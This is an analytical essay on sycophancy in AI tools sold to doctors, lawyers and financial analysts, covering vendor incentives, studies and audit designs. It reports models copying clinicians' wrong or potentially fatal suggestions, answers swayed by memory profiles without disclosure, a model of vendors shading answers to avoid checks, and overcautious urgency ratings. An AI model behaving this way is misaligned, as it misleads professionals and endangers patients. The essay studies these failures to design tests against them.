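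The Redress guide is advice from a consultancy that sells help with licensing. It doesn't show how often usage decides a renewal, or that candour reduces usage at work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with the public, extra sycophancy made people slightly less eager to use a chatbot again. The route from usage to sycophancy is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured every step of it.

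Employers don't always want more usage, either. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T have capped their employees' use of AI, and that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of who used it most. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites a Bain consultancy survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* (Palazzolo) reports that large customers have been renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers.

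Pressure to cut costs doesn't necessarily favour candour. If an employer pays by usage, a blunt correction might save money by ending a long conversation, but instantly approving a bad draft might save money too. Usage can also affect the next contract, regardless of the quality of that usage. Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play* warns that vendors use past consumption as a baseline in renewal negotiations.

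There is little public evidence that buyers specify candour in contracts or test for it before they buy. Computer Weekly's article on sycophancy in enterprise AI recommends training users and designing models that disclose their uncertainty, but it names no buyer that has made candour a condition of purchase. Some buyers may do so privately, since contracts and procurement tests are often confidential. The liability terms that Mello and Guha recommend to hospitals would make a vendor pay for errors in its model's output, but a hospital could find it hard to prove that the AI's failure to raise an objection was such an error.

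### Why selective checking rewards agreement

An AI company can have a reason to make its AI sycophantic even if users never reward agreement. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company advertises a level of reliability, but a user doesn't know whether the AI is less reliable in their particular field. The company decides in advance how the AI will turn its evidence into answers, and wants users to stay as confident as possible that the AI is as reliable as advertised.

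Suppose an analyst thinks a company is worth $100 million, and the AI's evidence, taken alone, points to $150 million. The best estimate lies between the two, and is closer to $150 million when the evidence is more reliable. If the AI is as good as advertised, its evidence should get 90% of the weight, for a best estimate of $145 million. If the AI is poor at valuing this kind of company, its evidence might deserve only 40%, for a best estimate of $120 million. An honest but unreliable AI therefore tends to stay close to what its users already think, so answers far from the user's view are a sign of reliability, and an AI has to exaggerate to look more reliable than it is.

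Let *A* be the advertised weight on the evidence (0.9), *F* the weight it deserves in the user's field (0.4), and *q* the share of answers that the user checks against the truth. If she checks all answers at the same rate, the company does best to multiply the gap between the AI's honest estimate and her belief by a factor *k*, which solves

1/*k* − (*F*/*A*) × *k* = *q* × *F*/(1 − *A*) × (*k* − 1).

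The left side is the reputation the company gains by exaggerating answers slightly more, and the right side is what it loses when checks expose the exaggeration. For an honest AI, *k* is 1, so the right side is zero however often the user checks. The left side is still positive because *F* is smaller than *A*, so the company always gains reputation by exaggerating at least slightly.

| Share of answers the user checks | *k* | AI's answer when its honest estimate is $120 million |
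|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | $130 million |
| A quarter | 1.25 | $125 million |
| All | 1.10 | $122 million |

The result can reverse if users check surprising answers more often. Any check tends to hurt an unreliable AI, even an honest one, because its estimates are usually further from the truth than a reliable AI's. The company benefits when users don't check, and they check least when the AI tells them roughly what they already believe.

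In the simplest case, the company advertises near-perfect reliability. It then does best by minimising the chance of a check multiplied by the expected squared error the check would reveal. Suppose the AI's honest estimate is still $120 million, with a typical error of about $23 million, which gives an expected squared error of 540. The analyst checks 30% of answers that match her belief, and this rate rises by one percentage point for every $1 million between the answer and her belief.

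| AI's answer | Chance of a check | Expected squared error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million (honest) | 50% | 540 | 270 |
| $113 million | 43% | 589 | 253 |
| $100 million (complete agreement) | 30% | 940 | 282 |

Shading the answer by $7 million makes the analyst noticeably less likely to check it and adds little to the expected error, while agreeing completely adds too much error. If the analyst checked every answer at the same rate, the honest answer would have the lowest product and the company would gain nothing by shading it.

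In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, users rarely check unsurprising answers but check nearly a quarter of very surprising ones. The company's best policy is then to shift about 85% of answers towards the user's belief. If users check a quarter of all answers, however surprising, the company's best policy is to exaggerate every answer by about 19%.

A firm that investigates only the answers that contradict its staff therefore rewards sycophancy. Many firms probably do this without meaning to, since people usually look again only when an answer contradicts them. An audit should instead sample answers at random, including those that agreed with the professional. The vendor would still have a reason to exaggerate, but the exaggeration would be proportional, so the firm could estimate it from past cases and correct for it.

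The firm should also measure the AI's accuracy on the firm's own cases and tell its staff the results, because the incentive to distort depends on users not knowing how accurate the AI is. In the model, sycophancy disappears as the AI's reliability in the user's field approaches the advertised level. When advertised reliability is high, sycophancy is worst on topics where the AI's remaining uncertainty is large compared with how much its honest answers vary. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which AIs adopted a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often in international law than in elementary mathematics, so a law firm shouldn't assume that a tool that resists users' wrong answers in arithmetic will also resist them in law.

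Cheng and Reshidi's theoretical model describes what vendors have reason to do, but they offer no evidence that any vendor trains its AI this way. The model assumes that a check reveals the truth immediately, but a bank may wait years to learn what a company was worth. One firm's audits would also barely affect an AI that the vendor trains for millions of users, though the audits could help the firm choose between vendors.

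Users may not have good reason to check surprising answers more often than others. In the model, a user who wants only an accurate estimate should check surprising answers slightly less often, because they are more likely to come from a reliable AI. Checking them more often makes sense when acting on them has larger consequences, such as when an analyst would have to reopen a signed deal.

### Sycophancy in financial work

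In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues tested eight AI models on two sets of financial questions. The models answered one set from material in the prompt and the other as agents, using tools to find figures in company filings and do calculations. The researchers, who all work for the AI vendor Writer, then tried to mislead the models. They told a model that its answer was wrong, proposed a different answer, or gave it a profile of the user's beliefs and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer.

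The table shows how often two of the models were right.

| | No interference | Told it was wrong | Offered a different answer | Given a misleading profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, material in prompt | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, material in prompt | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, agent | 67% | 67% | 69% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, agent | 65% | 63% | 44% | 66% |

GPT-5.2 lost almost half its accuracy on the first set of questions when it had a profile showing what the user was inclined to believe. A bank that tested the model only by arguing with it would have missed this, because argument rarely swayed it. Irrelevant extra information lowered both models' accuracy only to 83%, so most of the drop came from the content of the profiles. In the agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 was unaffected by a profile in the prompt, but its accuracy fell to 54% when the profile came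 from a simulated memory tool.

The models' answers rarely disclosed this influence. When the profile came through the memory tool in the agent tasks, 2% of GPT-5.2's answers acknowledged its effect, and none of Claude Opus 4.5's did. This is a problem for employers because a memory feature that saves an analyst time by storing her clients and methods may also record that she has been optimistic about a company for years. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy.

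Zhao and colleagues wrote the profiles to contradict the right answers, so real profiles would probably do less harm. Some departures from the expected answer might even be reasonable, such as when a user prefers a different way of calculating a ratio, though a candid AI would then say which method it had used. Using another AI to remove biased information helped only partly, raising accuracy on the first set of questions from 49% to 67% for GPT-5.2 and from 55% to 71% for Claude Opus 4.5.

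### When the AI sees the doctor's diagnosis

When a doctor asks an AI for a second opinion, it may repeat her own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others first wrote their diagnoses and next steps, then pasted these into the AI along with the case. In both groups, the AI was supposed to analyse the case independently and then write a comparison showing where it and the physician disagreed.

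In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had seen them first and 3% where it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI's answers even though it was instructed to disregard them.

Everett and colleagues made this comparison after the trial and between different physicians' cases, so it doesn't directly show a list changing. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using the trial's data to run GPT-4o on cases with and without the clinician's reasoning. When the reasoning was included, the share of runs in which GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

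Both groups of physicians in the trial still did better than physicians without AI, who scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did better by 8.9 percentage points. The AI's copying might have contributed to this, but physicians may also have been more willing to adopt good suggestions before committing to an answer.

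A satisfaction survey would not have revealed the copying. Of the physicians who saw the AI first, 96% enjoyed working with it, as did 98% of those who gave it their own answers. Nearly all of both groups also said its recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. Some of the second group's added confidence probably came from seeing their own ideas repeated. A hospital that based its renewal decision on such a survey would have no reason to ask for a more independent tool.

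The earlier evidence suggested that doctors who judge a case first defer less to an AI's mistakes. This trial suggests that the AI also should not see their judgement. A hospital could have the doctor record a diagnosis in a separate form and reveal it to the AI only after the AI has produced its own list. Their opinions would then be independent, so agreement between them would be some evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

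Lopez and colleagues also measured what happens when the doctor is wrong. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight AI models, which differed partly in how much they reasoned before answering. Each version analysed the cases alone, then again with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis. When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the AIs included it about 20 percentage points more often on average than when working alone. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the AIs included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

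Much of the improvement from good reasoning may just be copying, since the right diagnosis was on the list. Copying is dangerous when the clinician proposes something harmful. Of the next steps that expert clinicians had judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once over 20 runs of each case, while the version of Gemini 3 Pro that did the most reasoning repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the AIs. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if an AI had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if it had chosen the right one.

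| | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 3 points |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 41 points |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 20 points |
| Qwen3, extended reasoning | 12% | 7% | 5 points |

GPT-4o was almost purely sycophantic, and Qwen3 was almost purely stubborn. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, so a buyer who pays for more reasoning may also get a more stubborn model. Whether GPT-5 serves a hospital better with or without extended reasoning depends on how often the hospital's doctors are right when they disagree with it. Vendors have since released newer models, so these figures are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the results.

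Hospitals can reduce some of this without retraining the model. When Lopez and colleagues told GPT-5 that the user was an inexperienced clinician, or began the clinician's message with "I am not confident in my reasoning", misleading input no longer lowered its chance of including the right diagnosis, and good input still helped. A hospital could add such a line automatically, so that senior doctors wouldn't have to express doubts they don't have. But the line would not be enough to guard against the most dangerous advice, because GPT-5 still repeated potentially fatal suggestions about as often as before.

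### Testing whether a legal AI follows the lawyer's wishes

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a test for this kind of influence in legal AI. It discusses the insurer Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI, which concerns a woman who wanted to reopen a disability claim she had settled. Her lawyer told her that she had signed a release. According to the post, she showed ChatGPT his letter and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion that, according to Nippon's complaint, ChatGPT drafted.

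The tester twice gives the AI the same facts and the same neutral task, such as assessing the lawyer's letter. Only one version includes a hint that the user hopes the letter is wrong. The tester compares the AI's conclusions, its confidence, the authorities it cites, how it treats unfavourable law and what it recommends. The tester then changes a fact that should matter, such as whether the user signed the release, and checks that the answer changes. The post recommends repeating this many times and over whole conversations, because an AI might answer one question well and still drift towards the user's view.

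The proposal is about people without lawyers, but a law firm could use the same test. This table gives invented results for three tools. Each figure is the share of runs in which the tool concludes that the client can reopen the settlement.

| | No hint | User hopes to reopen it | Client never signed the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid AI | 10% | 10% | 95% |
| Sycophantic AI | 10% | 45% | 95% |
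| Stubborn AI | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The last column prevents a tool from passing simply by never changing its answer. Stanford Law School also considers automatic disagreement as serious a defect as automatic agreement, and counts a refusal to engage as an answer. The number of runs matters because an AI can respond differently to the same prompt. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points with 100 runs of each version, but it could produce a gap of 40 points with ten.

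Lawyers often legitimately ask for the strongest argument for their client, so a firm would need to adapt the test to ask for an assessment of the client's position instead. The AI should give the same assessment whichever side the lawyer represents. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest putting the hint in the tool's memory in some runs, since an AI that resists a lawyer's stated hopes may still follow what it has stored about her. Because the test detects only whether an answer changes, the firm should run it on closed cases, where it can also check whether the answer was right.

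## Selling AI directly to the individual professional

Hospitals can test an AI before buying it, but many doctors no longer wait for them to buy one. OpenEvidence, which Daniel Nadler founded in 2022, makes a chatbot that answers clinical questions from medical journals and guidelines and links to the research. It is free to verified US clinicians and earns its money mainly from advertising. "We treated physicians like consumers," Nadler says in *Have a thorny medical question?* (Miami Herald, 2026, first published in The New York Times).

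If users' wish to be agreed with shapes AI tools, a tool like this should be especially agreeable, since the doctor can adopt or drop it without asking anyone.

### From the doctor's phone to the hospital's records

OpenEvidence had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and more than 703,000 in June 2026, according to a JAMA study cited by 康 (2026), in *OpenEvidence 推免費電子病歷整合服務 全美醫院皆可串接*. The company's own counts of questions have also risen. OpenEvidence (2025) reported about 358,000 consultations by physicians in July 2024 and more than 8.5 million a month a year later. A Business Wire release reported over 20 million for January 2026, and by the spring the company was claiming 30 million a month. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, cites a company figure of more than 42 million in one month.

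Hospitals adopted OpenEvidence later, when their doctors had largely made the choice already. Mount Sinai's executives learned in a 2025 meeting with the company that a third of their 9,000 doctors were already regular users. Sutter Health (2026) announced in February that it would bring OpenEvidence into its electronic health records. Mount Sinai followed on 31 March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*, and Cedars-Sinai (2026) on 20 May. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature* reports that all three skipped the usual pilot projects. Nicholas Gavin, Mount Sinai's chief clinical innovation officer, explained that doctors "were asking for it", and his counterpart at Cedars-Sinai cited clinicians' strong preference for OpenEvidence's usability.

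In May 2026 all three health systems were using the version with advertising. Nadler said then that the company was also developing an ad-free enterprise version, with a business model like Anthropic's, for large systems that wanted one. On 3 December the company began offering its enterprise product free to every US hospital (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*), with no licence or integration fees (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). If hospitals don't pay, advertising is the obvious alternative source of revenue.

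Even a hospital that pays nothing for the tool has leverage, because it can refuse to connect the tool to its patients' records. That connection seems valuable. The company says that six months after launch at Cedars-Sinai, more than 60% of queries there drew on the patient's record. A hospital could agree to connect the tool only if tests show that it doesn't give way to a doctor's mistaken view.

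### What a doctor's attention is worth

Stenlund reports that OpenEvidence had booked $100 million of advertising by the end of 2025 and that its advertising revenue should reach $400–500 million in 2026. The 2026 figure works out to roughly $570 to $710 for each of its 703,000 monthly users. In *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM*, an investor-research estimate from 2025, Sacra says that UpToDate, an older medical reference, charges hospitals $500 a seat. OpenEvidence may therefore earn at least as much from advertising to each doctor as UpToDate earns from each hospital seat.

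OpenEvidence would lose that money sooner than UpToDate's publisher, which keeps the hospital's fee until renewal even if a doctor takes offence. OpenEvidence loses chances to show a doctor advertisements as soon as she stops asking it questions. At an average of 30 million questions a month, the forecast revenue is $1.10 to $1.40 per question, so if an objection led her to ask ten fewer questions, the company would lose $11 to $14.

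That is only a rough guide, because the published figures are inconsistent. The company says it shows doctors ads on 5% of their questions, so each of those questions would have to bring in more than $20. But Sacra estimated that advertisers paid $70 to $150 or more per thousand views, or about 7 to 15 cents a view. Either the company shows many more ads than it says or the sources count different things.

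### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI offers AI both to health systems and directly to clinicians. In January 2026 it introduced OpenAI for Healthcare, which health systems deploy to their physicians. In the spring it added ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to any physician, physician assistant, nurse practitioner or pharmacist it can verify in the US. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI targets physicians with free ChatGPT, escalating AI race in healthcare*, the free version is for clinicians whose organisations have no central AI tool.

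A health system can negotiate over the version it deploys and test it before signing, while a doctor with the free version can only choose whether to use it. The free version might still influence what hospitals buy later. EMARKETER suggests that doctors' familiarity with ChatGPT could give OpenAI an edge.

A hospital shouldn't assume that the two versions answer alike, even if they share a model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) tested how AI models review excerpts from research methods. Verdicts on the same excerpt varied with the product, and with whether the researchers used a consumer product or an API, the connection that software developers use. Telling the models that the user was confident or an authority did not produce false reassurance. The models more often erred by recommending changes to methods that were already sound. Reviewing methods is very different from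 treating patients, but the result suggests that a hospital should test the exact version its staff will use.

### When staff can turn to another tool

*Unapproved use*, often called "shadow AI", means using an AI tool at work without the employer's permission or oversight. It limits how candid an employer can make its own tool, because staff who tire of that tool's objections can switch to an unapproved one.

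In the invented example at the start, the professionals were $5,000 worse off with the firm's candid AI than with a tool that never objected. If such a tool were now free to download, the firm could respond by having its AI raise only its 60 most confident objections. Of these, 50 are correct, and professionals again act on half.

| | All objections | Surest objections only |
|---|---|---|
| Objections per 1,000 opinions | 125 | 60 |
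| Errors averted if everyone uses the tool | 40 | 25 |
| Firm's gain (95%) | $380,000 | $237,500 |
| Professionals' net result | −$5,000 | +$500 |

The professionals would now choose the firm's tool over the silent one. The firm gives up $142,500 of its possible gain, but that is better than owning a strict tool that nobody uses. In practice, some staff would keep using the strict version, and it remains the better choice for the firm as long as staff use it for more than 62.5% of their opinions. That threshold assumes the opinions they take elsewhere are typical. It would be higher if they mostly used another tool for the opinions they expect the AI to question.

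It is much less clear that professionals leave tools for this reason. Offcall, a career information service for doctors, surveyed 1,000 physicians in 2025 and found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly triple the share who used ChatGPT. In an American Medical Association survey that EMARKETER cites, 72% of physicians reported using AI in practice, up from 48% a year earlier. These figures include both approved and unapproved use. Mount Sinai's one-third comes closer to measuring unapproved use, but it covers one employer and doesn't record anyone's motives.

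Doctors and vendors mostly cite speed and access as the reasons. Gavin first noticed OpenEvidence when two medical students and a resident consulted it within seconds of meeting a puzzling patient. Ania Bilski, an emergency doctor who also works for the company, says she is never at a workstation when she needs an answer. Abridge, a rival that sells to health systems, says adoption happens "one clinician at a time, on tools the organization did not select", and complains that patient information is sent along with the question. Employers' rules reflect the same worry. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that MaineHealth tells its doctors not to enter protected health information.

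None of these reports mentions disagreement, though people might not admit, or even notice, that they dropped a tool because it contradicted them. Most of these doctors seem to have found their own tools because their hospital offered none, so few are likely to have been escaping a candid one. Lawyers can also use personal accounts, but the sanctioned lawyers described earlier got into trouble by trusting an AI's work without checking it, which doesn't suggest they were avoiding criticism. Staff might be more likely to switch to personal accounts once employers provide tools that object often.

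### Whether tools sold to doctors are more agreeable

A direct test would put the same question, based on a false premise, to a tool that doctors choose themselves and to one that hospitals buy. The question might be what dose of a drug to give a patient whose kidney disease rules the drug out. A candid tool would correct the premise, while a sycophantic one would supply a dose. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind that includes OpenEvidence.

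Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) come closest in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. They gave OpenEvidence 960 prompts asking how urgently a patient needed care. Some contained anchoring statements, which can pull a judgement towards a particular answer, but these did not detectably change OpenEvidence's recommendations (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88). The interval is wide, though. If OpenEvidence would otherwise give a recommendation half the time, an anchoring statement could change that to anywhere from about 38% to 65%.

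Jia and colleagues tested OpenEvidence on a benchmark that other researchers had already applied to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for the public. ChatGPT Health was susceptible to social anchoring and rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, compared with 12.5% for OpenEvidence. Both products are sold directly to individuals, so the sales channel can't explain the difference. Doctors may be more demanding customers than patients, OpenEvidence's reliance on medical literature may have helped, or the model behind ChatGPT Health may have been worse at the task.

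OpenEvidence's caution also led it to recommend too much urgency for 68.0% of patients who could have stayed at home, about the same as ChatGPT Health's 64.8%. A tool that nearly always recommends more care will resist a suggestion to do less, whether or not it has assessed the evidence. In 65 responses, all for milder cases, OpenEvidence declined to give an urgency level. Some of those refusals may have been candid, since the prompts described only symptoms and left out objective clinical data.

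In tests, general AI models can fail to correct false medical claims. *MedRedFlag* collected more than 1,100 patient questions from Reddit that rested on false assumptions, and found that models often failed to redirect the questioner, even when they had detected the mistake. Errors in clinical language can also go uncorrected. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that inserted one fabricated recommendation into real hospital discharge summaries. It concludes that current safeguards do not reliably separate fact from fabrication when a claim comes in familiar clinical wording.

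Models also vary in how easily they change their answers under pressure. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026), Gemini models resisted pressure best, followed by OpenAI's and then Anthropic's Claude models. All of them changed their answers more easily on multiple-choice questions with clear answers than on ambiguous diagnoses. If vendors build on models like these, a tool sold to hospitals could be as sycophantic as one sold to doctors.

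So the prediction remains mostly untested. The evidence on OpenEvidence gives it little support, but that evidence comes from a trial of urgency ratings, which can't show what happens when a doctor defends her own diagnosis. A better test would be the one Lopez and colleagues ran on general models, in which a simulated clinician argued for right and wrong diagnoses.

### Choosing a tool for its evidence

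The case against the prediction is that doctors choose these tools for evidence and would leave one that misled them. Vendors do compete on reliability. OpenEvidence has added a feature that grades the quality of the studies it cites (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). Its rival Doximity, whose AI tools more than 190 health systems have bought, has made clinical reliability a major part of its pitch (Landi, 2026, *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*).

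Some doctors also say they value being challenged. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, who considers himself an AI skeptic, told The New York Times that AI forces you to think about "why you might be wrong".

OpenEvidence's press release, reposted on Webull as *Physicians Choose OpenEvidence Over Every Other AI Chatbot Combined*, argues from *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they value better than their words do. It cites *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), in which 101 physicians wrote management plans for real consultation cases, some of them with any tool they liked. By the company's account, physicians who were free to choose used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of responses and all other outside AI tools in 19.8%. On those figures, at least 57.9% of responses involved no outside AI, so physicians most often used none. Those who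 chose OpenEvidence may also have done so because they already knew it.

Another comparison suggests that doctors do care about sources. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which AI had written them. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on every measure. Its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points for accuracy and 39 for source quality. In the main analysis, however, the physicians saw no citations and judged source quality from the text, which shows that an answer can sound well sourced. The results were similar for physicians who did see citations.

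OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. Feng and colleagues also excluded questions from the middle of a conversation, where a doctor would push back on an answer she disliked.

Other tests favour the general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, reached that conclusion. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports scores from *Nature Medicine* of 88.0% for GPT and 62.6% for OpenEvidence on open-ended medical conversations. If doctors promptly abandoned less accurate tools, results like these should have slowed OpenEvidence's growth. Doctors may not have seen the scores, or may reasonably care more about answers they can trace to a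 journal.

Doctors can punish an AI product only for the failures they notice. A made-up reference is easy to expose. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's citations and confirmed none as fabricated, though it did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. Omissions are harder to spot. Wu and colleagues found that clinical tools that search medical sources made fewer severe errors than general models, but omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors across the systems they tested.

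Suppose one tool invents a reference in 10 of every 1,000 answers, and doctors catch half of them. Another omits a needed objection in 40 of every 1,000 answers, and doctors notice one omission in 50. Doctors would notice five failures by the first tool and fewer than one by the second, so they would probably stop using the first, although the second fails four times as often. The risk of losing customers gives a vendor good reason to cite real studies but much less reason to tell a doctor something she didn't ask about.

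How much this matters depends on what doctors use the tool for. A doctor who looks up a drug interaction usually has no opinion for the AI to flatter. The most common theme of the questions in Feng and colleagues' study was treatments and their toxicity, ahead of diagnosis, and many of those questions are probably requests for facts. But Long, who began by asking OpenEvidence factual questions, now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner". The more doctors use it to discuss judgements they have already made, the more it will matter whether it objects.

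### Telling the advertiser's influence from the user's

Advertising adds a second possible source of bias, and it doesn't always favour agreement. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient doesn't need an expensive new drug. An AI biased towards pleasing the doctor will tend to agree, while one biased towards the drug's maker will tend to contradict her. The second might seem more candid to her.

A tester could separate the influence of the doctor's stated view from that of the advertising by varying each independently. In this invented example, the evidence supports the drug in 40% of cases, and each figure is how often the AI recommends it.

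| | No ads, doctor against | No ads, doctor in favour | Ads, doctor against | Ads, doctor in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid AI | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| AI that follows the user | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| AI that follows the advertiser | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Outsiders can't switch a drug company's advertising on and off, but they could test whether it affects an AI's answers by comparing similar drugs that differ in how heavily their makers advertise, or by comparing versions of a tool with and without ads. None of the evaluations of OpenEvidence described here varied the advertising, so they can't show whether it affects the answers. Even if it doesn't, the ads could still influence the doctor, who sees them during the five seconds or so she waits for a reply.

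Cedars-Sinai defends the ads by noting that medical journals have long carried them. The comparison is reasonable as far as the advertiser is concerned, but unlike a journal article, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot's answer is written for each doctor and can be adapted to what she seems to believe. Removing the ads would remove the drug company's influence but wouldn't prevent the chatbot from adapting its answers in this way.

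## How an employer gets professionals to act on AI objections

Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has been trying since 2024 to get its clinicians to act on an AI's objections. Researchers have published detailed figures on what the clinicians did.

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda gave these clinicians AI Consult, a button in the patient record that sent their notes to an OpenAI model and returned comments. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers the next eight months. Clinicians' use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47%, and 99.5% of their ratings were positive. In interviews, 20 staff said the tool complemented their own judgement, and eight described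 it as a way of learning.

But clinicians tended to press the button when a case puzzled them but not when it looked familiar, so the AI had little chance to correct mistakes they didn't suspect. They could also choose the kind of comment they got, and most often chose a short summary. In September Penda added an option that graded the clinician's own notes, which made up only 1% of that month's use, though staff had had little time to discover it.

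Clinicians who liked the tool did not necessarily act on its advice, either. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed comments. The AI's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of these visits, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of them.

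### Checking every visit

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checks every visit, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). When a clinician fills in the patient record's field for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of how to grade problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

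| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up, which they must view and acknowledge before continuing |

Even after a red pop-up, the clinician can leave the decision as it was.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was uncomfortable. Checking at the end of each field lets clinicians change their minds before anyone else knows what they had decided, which makes being corrected much less embarrassing. These checks have to be fast, so Penda chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason for longer.

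### The "left in red" rate

To see whether clinicians heeded the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits in which the AI's last response in at least one category was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold and gets a red alert. If she removes the antibiotic, the AI checks again and will probably return green. If she keeps it, the visit ends "left in red".

Penda randomly gave the new version to half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half it ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the AI's responses without showing them to the clinician. This gave Penda a baseline, because clinicians sometimes fix a problem without prompting. At the start, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Over the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts did only slightly better than those who didn't, although Penda's own review found the red alerts generally sound.

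Some of this was a technical problem. A clinician can leave a visit in red because she rejects the alert, acknowledged it without reading it, or didn't see it in time. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system had become so slow that many responses arrived late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

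Such details may have mattered in the death of one infant, who came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

### Coaching and rankings

From March 2025, Penda pushed clinicians to use the alerts. Managers and respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached people individually. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which a red alert had led to better care. Penda also told each clinician their own "left in red" rate and their decile among peers, which surprised many of them. Korom and colleagues describe rewards of recognition and standing, and don't mention cash.

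By the end of the study in April, clinicians who saw the alerts left about 20% of visits in red, compared with 40% for those who didn't. They also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of their visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed between 45% and 50%.

The study covered 39,849 visits. To measure errors, 108 outside physicians rated the written records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the AI.

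| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

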